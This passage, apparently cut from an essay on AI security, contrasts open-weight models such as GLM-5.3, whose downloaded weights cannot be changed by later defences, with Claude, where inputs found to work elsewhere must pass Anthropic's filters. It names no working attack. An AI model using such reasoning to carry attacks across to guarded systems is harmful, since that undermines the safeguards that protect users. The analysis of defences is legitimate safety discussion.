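Better defences can limit what the next such model learns, but they have no effect on weights that people have already downloaded. But a tester who finds an input that works on GLM-5.3 still has to send it to Claude to find out whether it works there too, and Anthropic's filters can check it when it arrives.
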